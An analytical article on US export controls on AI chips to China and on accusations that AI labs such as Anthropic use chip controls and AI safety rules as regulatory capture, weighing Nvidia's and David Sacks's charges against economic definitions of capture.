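# Regulatory capture and AI labs: how lobbying for chip export controls is judged

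## How chip export controls work and what regulatory capture means

Export controls are rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, which are processors powerful enough to train or run leading AI models. Nvidia, a Californian chip designer, sells the best-known ones, the H100, H200 and Blackwell. The US government's stated aim is to limit the computing power (compute) available to Chinese AI developers and China's armed forces.

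American companies disagree about these rules, and each side accuses the other of shaping policy for profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presses the government for tighter controls. Nvidia, some investors and some officials say Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors it would otherwise have to outperform. Supporters of the controls reply that chip sellers have persuaded the government to loosen rules that protect national security. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, face a similar accusation over safety rules for AI models.

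Each camp calls the other's success "regulatory capture", usually in a loose sense. The term has a stricter meaning in economics and political science, which fits the labs less well than their critics suppose because of how the controls work and whom they restrict.

### How the Commerce Department restricts a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the US system of chip export controls. A sale may need its permission because of the chip's performance, the country it is going to, or the company that wants it.

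BIS's Commerce Control List describes goods with both civilian and military uses by their technical characteristics, not by brand. For AI chips the main characteristic is total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the score comes out about the same whichever speed the seller advertises. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, exporting a chip with a score of 4,800 or more to China has required a licence. BIS also looks at performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip, because a buyer could otherwise wire together many small chips that each stay under the limit.

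These measures took their present form because Nvidia had designed around the earlier ones. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, describes how this happened. The October 2022 controls covered the A100 and H100, chips that combined high speed with a fast link to other chips. Nvidia cut the speed of the link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and offered the results to China as the A800 and the H800, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its language model. A year after the October 2022 controls, BIS rewrote the thresholds to cover both chips. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, making it better suited to running a trained model than to training a new one. None of this was evasion in the legal sense, because Nvidia used the published thresholds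 to design chips it was still allowed to sell.

The licence requirement applies to China and, since January 2023, to Macau. The October 2023 rules added licence requirements worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies headquartered in China, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by buying through an office elsewhere. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also cover a chip made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if the chip never enters the United States. This rule matters a great deal because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips.

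Export controls also depend on the customer. BIS maintains an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and an exporter needs a licence to send them listed goods. The list's weakness is that it covers only the organisations named on it. In November 2020 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not add Honor to the list, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers.

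A chip that requires an export licence can still be sold if BIS approves the application. BIS announces in advance whether it will review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial. Officials can approve a sale even under a presumption of denial, as BIS confirmed in 2023. An administration can therefore change what reaches China without changing the list of controlled chips.

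In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 is under both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200, with a total processing performance of around 36,000, is not. Under the terms in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United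 States has tested the product. Shipments of the same chips from third countries, and transfers within China, still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Because the executive branch has so much discretion, anyone who wants looser or tighter controls needs to persuade only a handful of people there, and any change they win can be reversed just as quickly. This is why supporters of the controls now want Congress to write them into statute. The Congressional Research Service raised that option in 2025 as a way to counter pressure from China and from industry to dilute the rules.

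Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. An exporter is liable largely for what it knew about the end use of its goods, although BIS publishes "red flags" that oblige companies to ask questions. BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers inside China, and chips can also reach China through other countries. Violators do face penalties when investigators can prove a case. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021, a decade after the university was added to the Entity List in 2015. The Congressional Research Service puts the penalties at about $213 million. In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that the government was stepping up its work against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has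 Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Better policing of shipments would not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power. A company that rents time on Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad imports nothing, so a rule about shipping hardware does not easily reach it. The Biden administration tried to restrict such access with a rule issued in its last days in office, but the next administration withdrew it.

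### The main decisions since 2022

Under President Biden the controls mostly grew. After the rules of 2022 and 2023, BIS extended them in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List. The most ambitious step, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, would have sorted countries into tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could have bought advanced AI chips without a licence. Most other countries would have received them through approved data centres, with a cap on the total computing power that each company could place in each country. Applications to export to China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

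The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened chip export controls. In the spring of 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence for China, and it added dozens of Chinese organisations to the Entity List. It then reversed course on the H20. According to the Congressional Research Service's timeline, BIS granted a licence in July, and in August, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had met President Trump, it emerged that the US government would take 15% of the proceeds. Those terms raised a legal question, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences. They also gave the government a direct financial interest in granting licences.

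The H200 decision followed the same pattern on a larger scale. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a 25% fee for the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. Peters told the House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026. Beijing also influences whether chips are sold. After Washington cleared the H20, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about it, and in September 2025 the regulator effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

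Congress also tried to take some of the decision away from the executive branch. It usually does this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because it nearly always passes. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, attached the GAIN AI Act to the Senate's version. It would have given American customers the chance to buy advanced AI chips before a company could export them to China. A Senate amendment from the same year shows how such a rule might work. The exporter would certify that US buyers had a right of first refusal, that the sale would create no backlog of American orders, and that the foreign buyer was getting no better terms. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final NDAA in December 2025, according to the blog Spiegelstuff (2025).

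Banks nonetheless considers the GAIN AI Act a partial success. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the H200 rule incorporates the act's "core principles." The claim has some basis, since the rule requires an applicant to show BIS that American customers will not lose production capacity. But that requirement concerns overall supply and gives no American buyer a right to the chips.

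Three other bills gathered support in 2026: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. They split the technology industry, but Curi (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, that all three had left the House Foreign Affairs Committee with substantial bipartisan backing.

| Date | Decision or bill | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
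| October 2022 | First controls by chip performance | Requires licences to send the most capable AI chips, and some chipmaking equipment, to China | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | Revised thresholds | Extends the controls to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2022 limits | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Sets up worldwide licensing in three tiers of countries | Congressional Research Service |
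| April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Stops Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule | Ends the three-tier plan and its proposed limits on rented computing | Congressional Research Service |
| July–August 2025 | H20 reversal | Licenses H20 sales to China, with 15% of proceeds for the US government | Congressional Research Service |
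| 8 December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales | Opens case-by-case licensing, in force from 15 January 2026, with a 25% fee | Pillsbury |
| 2025 | GAIN AI Act | Gives US customers first call on advanced AI chips; negotiators dropped it in December 2025 | Spiegelstuff |
| 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act | Requires notice to Congress, and time for review, before Commerce licenses sensitive chips for adversary nations | Curi |
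| 2026 | Chip Security Act | Requires companies to track their AI chips, to counter smuggling | Curi |
| 2026 | MATCH Act | Presses US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Curi |

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the fiscal 2027 NDAA that they had negotiated with the House. It includes all three measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported the same day that the House could vote within the week. To become law, the text still needed to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. The bill had been more contested than usual. The House passed its own earlier version by only 216 votes to 212, and Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributed the near party-line split to Democratic objections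 to the war in Iran, which are unrelated to chips.

The negotiators' version of the AI OVERWATCH Act has two separate provisions, according to Banks's summary in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). Exports of the most advanced chips to "countries of concern" would remain banned for at least 18 months. Commerce could still license exports of less advanced chips, one application at a time, after certifying to Congress that the exports will not reduce American supply, breach existing controls on users or allow unauthorised remote access. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, likewise told Reuters that the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. In September Curi had described the 18 months as a period of review, but Banks and McGuire both describe it as the length of a ban. On this reading, Commerce could still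 license H200 exports, and Congress would write into law roughly the line that the Trump administration had already drawn.

McGuire also said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still bar foreign suppliers from using American technology in certain key chipmaking tools that China is now free to buy. The bill would also oblige Commerce to require licences for remote access to AI chips, a gap that the Diffusion Rule was meant to close.

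### What counts as regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He wrote that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Stigler treated regulation as a good that politicians supply and industries demand. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products or fixed prices, and it offers votes and campaign money in return. It tends to prevail over the public because each firm has far more at stake than each citizen. If a rule is worth a billion dollars to five firms and costs each citizen three dollars, only the firms will hire lobbyists. Dickinson, a law professor who is sceptical of new technology laws in general, expects the largest technology companies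 to use the same advantage to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

Stigler's theory that regulation serves industry is powerful but a little too easy to confirm, because anyone who expects this will see every rule that a firm likes as proof. Firms often like good rules because they benefit from them, as airlines do from air traffic control.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, tightened the definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say an industry has captured regulation when its own deliberate actions repeatedly direct laws, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards the industry's. A single favour does not meet this definition. An official who helps an industry for reasons unrelated to its actions has not been captured either, however much the industry gains.

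In the same book Carpenter set a standard of proof for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser should do three things:

1. Give a defensible account of the public interest in the matter, specific enough for others to dispute.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and that its actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

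Most accusations of capture skip at least one of these. For chip controls, the account of the public interest is the hardest to supply, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it. If the public interest lies in keeping compute away from Chinese AI developers for as long as possible, approving the H200 was a shift away from it. If it lies in keeping those developers dependent on American chips, so that Huawei and others have fewer customers for their own, the approval corrected the mistake of the earlier ban. An accuser who assumes either view without defending it has assumed most of the conclusion. The Congressional Research Service records both views among the people who lobby and advise Congress.

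Showing a shift in policy is easier, since the decisions have dates, but its direction depends on the starting point. After the H200 approval, American policy was still much stricter than in early 2022, when Nvidia could sell China its best chips, but looser than when the Diffusion Rule was issued.

It is hard to show that lobbying caused a particular export decision, because many other things shape export policy. During the tariff talks of 2025, BIS reportedly held back new controls on China. In July of that year it lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. These trade concerns could have produced the H20 reversal even without lobbying. Whatever Anthropic's lobbying contributed to the chip bills in the 2027 NDAA, a scandal at Nvidia also contributed. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the measures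 gained momentum after revelations about Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information.

### Why the charge against the labs is a different one

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, and in most of the literature, the regulated industry is the one that does the capturing. For chip exports, that industry is chip making. Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD are the companies that must apply for licences, redesign products and give up sales. Anthropic and OpenAI buy or rent chips, and the controls on selling chips to China place no requirements on either company. So the textbook case of capture here would be a chip maker getting the government to weaken the controls. Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken regulation instead of using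 it to keep out competitors.

Critics allege that the labs want strict rules for others. Stigler also gave an example of this, the maximum weights that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways lobbied for low limits on these competitors where lorries threatened their short-haul freight, while farmers who owned lorries wanted high ones. Stigler found that the limits in different states broadly followed the balance between the two.

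Economists call the general strategy raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 paper of that name by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A company can get ahead by making its own product better or cheaper. It can also get ahead by making its competitors' inputs, or their compliance with the law, more expensive. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that this can be a more attractive strategy than selling below cost to drive a competitor out, because the company need not lose money first and the competitor need not go bankrupt. The strategy can even pay when it raises the company's own costs. Say a new rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit that a company sells and $4 to the cost of each unit that its rivals sell, and that the market price rises by $2 as a result. The company makes $1 more on every unit it still sells, and its rivals make $2 less. At unchanged sales, the condition is that the price must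 rise by more than the company's own cost:

$$\Delta p > \Delta c_{\text{own}}$$

Chip controls would be an unusually cheap form of regulatory capture for American AI labs. They make compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek but add no direct compliance cost for an American lab, so the lab would benefit from even a small resulting rise in its prices or market share. Whether the labs actually gain anything is an empirical question that depends on how much Chinese models compete for the same customers.

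Regulatory capture is harder to establish here than in most industries, because raising the costs of Chinese AI developers is the declared purpose of the chip controls. When railways raised the cost of hauling goods by lorry, they could not easily say that this was the purpose of the weight limit, which was supposed to protect roads and bridges. A lab that sincerely wanted the chip controls to succeed and a lab that only wanted weaker competitors would ask Congress for the same bill, and the bill would have the same effect on DeepSeek. Evidence that the controls hurt the labs' rivals therefore cannot settle the charge of capture. Carpenter's demands still apply in an adapted form, in which the accuser has to show that the labs pushed policy further than the public interest justified.

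Safety rules for AI models, unlike chip export controls, regulate the labs themselves. A lab that helped write safety rules only large companies could afford to follow would be both capturing its own regulator and raising its smaller rivals' costs.

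## Nvidia's charge that AI labs use export controls against competitors

Before Nvidia blamed any AI lab for export controls, it accused the government of using them to rig the market. The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, responded on the company's blog that the government was trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition." He wrote that officials had drafted the rule, which ran to more than 200 pages, in secret and that it covered technology already on sale in gaming PCs. He called its "anti-China" purpose a guise because he thought the rule would do nothing for American security.

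Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, noted that Nvidia's public attack on the rule was unusual for a company that had often left such fights to trade associations. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States and that 17% of its revenue came from China. The rule capped sales to most of the world, so it threatened far more than Nvidia's Chinese business. Microsoft and Oracle, which buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out, had also lobbied against it. At this stage Nvidia blamed only the Biden administration.

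### Baby bumps and lobsters

Anthropic entered the dispute three months later, on 29 April, when it sent the Commerce Department its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The company backed the rule and asked the government to strengthen it. Under the rule, buyers in the middle tier of countries could order up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, because a smuggler could place repeated orders just under the existing one. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and a way for middle-tier countries with secure data centres to earn larger allowances. It urged the government to keep the rule in force while making any changes.

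Anthropic's public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), followed a day later and is better remembered for two smuggling stories, one about processors hidden in a prosthetic baby bump and the other about graphics chips packed alongside live lobsters. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" and told American firms to "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge" instead.

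Both stories came from press reports, which Anthropic's filing cites. But the woman who faked a pregnancy was carrying more than 200 Intel processors of a kind used in ordinary PCs, and only the lobster shipment contained Nvidia chips. Neither story is much evidence of how AI chips reach China. Nvidia picked the most colourful evidence in the filing and left out a case in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since told a Senate committee that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

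The most quoted line of Nvidia's reply was "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Nolan presented it as an accusation against Anthropic, but the full statement, in TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025), is more ambiguous. Just before that line, Nvidia said that China has half of the world's AI researchers, and experts at every level of the industry. Read literally, the line is a prediction that the United States cannot beat China by regulation, which is a claim about whether the policy works. The insult to Anthropic is in the word "manipulate" and the advice to innovate instead.

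Anthropic stood by its filing and replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company." The Trump administration turned down Anthropic's request and rescinded the rule later that month. So this episode, the best-known exchange in the dispute, is not an example of successful capture, whatever Anthropic intended.

### From chips to motives

Over the following year, Nvidia said less about smuggling and more about why AI labs ask for regulation. In June 2025, Huang told reporters in Paris that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it," as Fortune (2025) reported. Amodei denied ever saying anything like it. When an interviewer asked him about the idea that he wanted to control the whole industry, he called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard."

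Nvidia then used the term "regulatory capture" itself, when a spokesperson accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source," according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Unlike the complaint in May, this one was about rules on models, and the supposed victims were competing developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic replied that Amodei had asked for a transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too.

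Huang has continued to attack his opponents' motives. TechSpot reported that he said on a podcast in January 2026 that no company should ask governments for more AI regulation, and that chief executives who do so have "deeply conflicted" intentions. TechSpot took him to mean Amodei. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, he said that frightening policymakers helps some people raise money and "sometimes it helps them secure regulatory capture." In April 2026, in *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the United States should sell AI chips to China at all. Huang answered that giving up the Chinese market harms American security and technological leadership, "all for the benefit of one company."

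That last answer conflates three claims: that the labs gain from export controls, that they support the controls in order to gain, and that the controls are bad for the United States. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a lab could profit from a good policy that it supports for unselfish reasons. It could also persuade the government to adopt a bad policy without having any selfish motive.

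### How the controls could profit an American lab

Nvidia mostly does not explain how export controls would help AI labs against their competitors, but the mechanism is easy to infer. The first step is that Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips have less computing power to train and run models.

The best evidence for this step comes from Anthropic. Its filing quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who named "the embargo on high-end chips" as a problem and said that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power to match American results. The filing also cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that American labs were increasing the compute they used for training about fivefold a year, and Chinese labs only threefold. At those rates the ratio between them grows by two thirds every year, and after three years it is

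$$\left(\tfrac{5}{3}\right)^3 \approx 4.6$$

times what it was at the start. The controls cannot explain all of this, though. By Epoch's account the Chinese slowdown began in late 2021, and the first controls on AI chips came in the autumn of 2022.

Less compute should then mean weaker Chinese models. This matters commercially because the leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Export controls do not stop an American cloud provider from hosting an already published DeepSeek model on chips it bought legally. But they can make the next model worse or delay its release, and leave Chinese companies with fewer chips for serving their own customers.

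A lab that keeps its model closed sets the price for it, whereas many companies can host the same open-weight model, and competition among them pushes its price down towards the cost of running it. Suppose a closed model does a job for $10 that costs the lab $3 in computing, and a Chinese open-weight model does the same job equally well for $4. The lab has to cut its price to about $4, and its margin falls from $7 to about $1. If export controls make the Chinese model worse, so that it botches one job in five, many customers will keep paying the lab well over $4 to avoid the trouble. The lab then gains from what Salop and Scheffman call raising rivals' costs.

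Finally, chips that Nvidia does not sell to China may become available to American buyers, since both sides say chips are in short supply. Anthropic told the Commerce Department that supply was limiting the compute available to American labs, and that there were not enough chips and electrical equipment to build data centres both at home and abroad in the near term. Huang told Stratechery in 2026 that the industry "couldn't double anything, really." He also told Patel that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts more than two or three years. If he is right, this part of the gain would be temporary. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models largely on chips from Google and Amazon, so some of the Nvidia chips that stayed in America would go to Anthropic's American rivals.

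So the labs plausibly gain something. How much they gain depends mainly on how many customers would switch to a Chinese model, which Huang did not estimate in these interviews.

### What Nvidia offers as evidence of intent

Huang infers the labs' motive from the fact that they are companies. "They're obviously CEOs, they're obviously companies," he said on the January podcast, and so "obviously they're advocating for themselves." This is a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's advice on export controls, but it applies equally to any company that lobbies a government, including Nvidia. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. He said that the ban on the H20 had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion and give up $15 billion of sales.

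Asking for regulation does not prove bad faith, and Huang seems to accept this. By June 2026 he was saying that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's own filing is better evidence, and it contains support for both sides. The passage on where companies build data centres most supports Nvidia's charge. In it, Anthropic praised the Diffusion Rule for ensuring that the construction boom would happen "in America and by American firms," and compared AI infrastructure with the solar panel and battery industries that the United States had lost. That is an argument for favouring domestic industry, and Anthropic is part of that industry. But Anthropic also asked the government to let middle-tier countries with good security buy more chips, which a lab that simply wanted to keep chips away from foreign buyers would have had no reason to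 suggest. A charge of intent needs to establish that Anthropic would have taken a different position if it had no money at stake, and the filing doesn't show that.

### Huang's case for selling to China

Most of Huang's argument supports only the claim that the controls are bad policy, whether or not Anthropic has a commercial interest in them.

Huang bases his argument on how computing platforms grow. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, the software used to program them. The more Nvidia chips there are, the more developers write for CUDA. Their work makes the chips more useful, so Nvidia sells more of them and attracts still more developers. Huang told Stratechery in 2025 that this loop is the reason for Nvidia's success. He also says that half of the world's AI researchers or developers are Chinese, so a policy that shuts Nvidia out of China leaves that half to build for another company's platform.

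Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips will write software for Huawei's instead. Because they publish their models, companies in the Middle East or Southeast Asia can download them, and will then want the hardware that runs them best. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He thinks American policy made the same mistake in telecoms equipment, where the country lost its own industry.

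Huang also objects to giving AI models priority over everything else. He describes the AI industry as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, applications at the top, and chips and models in between, and he wants American companies to win all five layers. In 2025 he said the Diffusion Rule would "protect one layer at the expense of everything else." This is the most respectable form of the complaint about the labs, because it doesn't depend on their having bad motives. Export controls do impose costs on chip makers for the sake of a lead in models, and it is fair to ask whether the lead is worth those costs.

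In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, while the rest of the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He does not ask for unlimited sales, and his position gives the definite account of the public interest that Carpenter's standard of proof requires.

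Patel, who said he was unsure of his own view and was playing devil's advocate, doubted that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on them. Tesla sold excellent electric cars in China and Apple sold excellent phones, but Chinese companies still came to dominate both markets. American labs already run their models on several makes of chip. Huang replied that "we are not a car." Drivers change brands easily, he argued, but moving software from one kind of chip to another takes a lot of work, which is why older designs such as Intel's x86 have lasted so long. He has a point about ordinary buyers, who will use whatever works out of the box. His argument is much less convincing for large developers, who have the engineers to move their software and, in America, have already done so.

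A more serious problem is that Beijing does not want the dependence Huang hopes to create, as its resistance to the H20 showed. Huang told Stratechery that this did not surprise him, because "of course, China would like to have their tech stack develop." He blames the earlier bans for giving Huawei time to grow. He may be right, but then lifting the controls now would not restore Nvidia's earlier position.

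The sharpest exchange was about security. Days before the interview, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company held back its public release. Patel said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Because an American lab built such a model first, American companies had time to repair their software. With more chips, a Chinese lab might have built one earlier, and could have run a million copies instead of a thousand.

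Huang answered that China already has all the compute this would take. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary capacity, and that Huawei had just had a record year and shipped millions of chips. Patel objected that Huawei's chips have a third to a half of the H200's performance, and that Chinese factories are stuck with an older process because they can't get the best chipmaking machines. Huang replied that China would use twice as many chips, since it has energy to spare. He preferred to deal with the danger through talks between American and Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for.

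Some of Huang's other answers undercut this one. He said that the United States has a hundred times as much compute as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that China has plenty. He also said that Nvidia's newest chips are 50 times better than the previous generation, although their transistors improved by only about 75%, because design and software matter more than manufacturing. He meant this to show that an old manufacturing process need not hold Huawei back, but it also suggests that a country without Nvidia's designs is missing most of the improvement. When Patel asked him to accept that selling compute to China has at least a potential downside, Huang answered with a downside of not selling it.

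Patel insisted that the question was a matter of degree, because any additional compute helps a Chinese lab train a better model or run more copies of it. Huang wanted him to admit in return that any additional sale helps the American technology industry. Both are probably right, but the policy argument depends on how much American market share would justify a given increase in Chinese compute, and neither tried to say.

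Huang's case against the controls also weakens his case against the labs. If China has all the compute it needs, the controls do not hold back Chinese models, so closed American models face the same competition as before and the labs gain little beyond some extra chips. If the controls do hold back Chinese models, the labs may well profit, since a shortage of compute in China would protect Anthropic's prices. But that shortage would also delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, giving American companies the time to repair their software that Patel described.

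## The charge that labs want safety rules only large firms can meet

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture against an AI lab. It concerned safety rules for AI models, not chips. In reply to a social media post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

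The alleged victims are American startups and developers of open-weight models. This accusation is closer to textbook regulatory capture than Nvidia's complaint about chip export controls, because safety rules apply to the labs themselves.

### How a safety rule could protect a large lab

Suppose a lab warns that advanced models could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and legislators respond by requiring tests, documentation and audits. Much of this work costs about the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. The lab that gave the warning can afford the work, which is too expensive for a company that might have competed with the lab.

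Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser in Washington, made this charge in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that only wealthy companies could pay for independent testing, and that Anthropic has the staff to comply with complicated rules while a ten-person startup does not. He compared the result to a drug market in which makers of brand-name medicines design the approval process for generics and make it so expensive that none appear.

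Miller gives no figures, but a made-up one shows how the effect depends on size. Assume that compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, however large or small it is. For a company with annual revenue $R$, the burden as a share of revenue is

$$\frac{\$5\text{ million}}{R}$$

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $100 million | 5% |
| $500 million | 1% |
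| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $65 billion | 0.008% |

The last row is roughly Anthropic's position in August 2026, when its revenue was running at $65 billion a year (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). A fixed cost of this kind discourages entry, because a startup that expects a profit of less than $5 million a year before compliance costs has no reason to open. Unlike the per-unit costs in Salop and Scheffman's theory, it need not change the prices that existing companies charge. Real costs would not be entirely fixed, since a lab with many powerful models has more to test, but this would only narrow the gap between large and small companies.

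Delay could matter even more than money. In August 2026 Sacks, who had left government, said that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI," referring to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. Models would wait for approval in the United States while Chinese developers carried on. A large lab can keep selling its current model during the wait, but a startup with a single product has nothing to sell until it is approved.

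Sacks was joining a quarrel that the investor Gavin Baker had started on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Kahn reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense." Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's account of this private remark is second-hand, and even if Amodei made the remark, a prediction about winning the market would not show that he planned to win it through regulation.

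The claim of fear-mongering has slightly better support, because Anthropic does talk about danger more than its main rival, OpenAI. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reproduces a *Financial Times* count of both companies' language in 2026. About 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The count measures emphasis and cannot show whether the warnings are exaggerated. The warnings may also have hurt Anthropic, since critics say they contributed to the government's restrictions on foreign access to its newest models in June 2026.

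### What the size thresholds do

According to Kahn, Amodei replied to Baker that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier labs and help smaller competitors. His best example is SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and under which they can be fined for breaking those protocols. Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

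The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and it reserves its main duties for those that also have revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains such a model still has lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, so Amodei's description is a little too generous. But the revenue threshold removes most of the problem in the table. The company that would have paid 25% of its revenue is exempt from the expensive duties, and the smallest company subject to them would pay about 1%.

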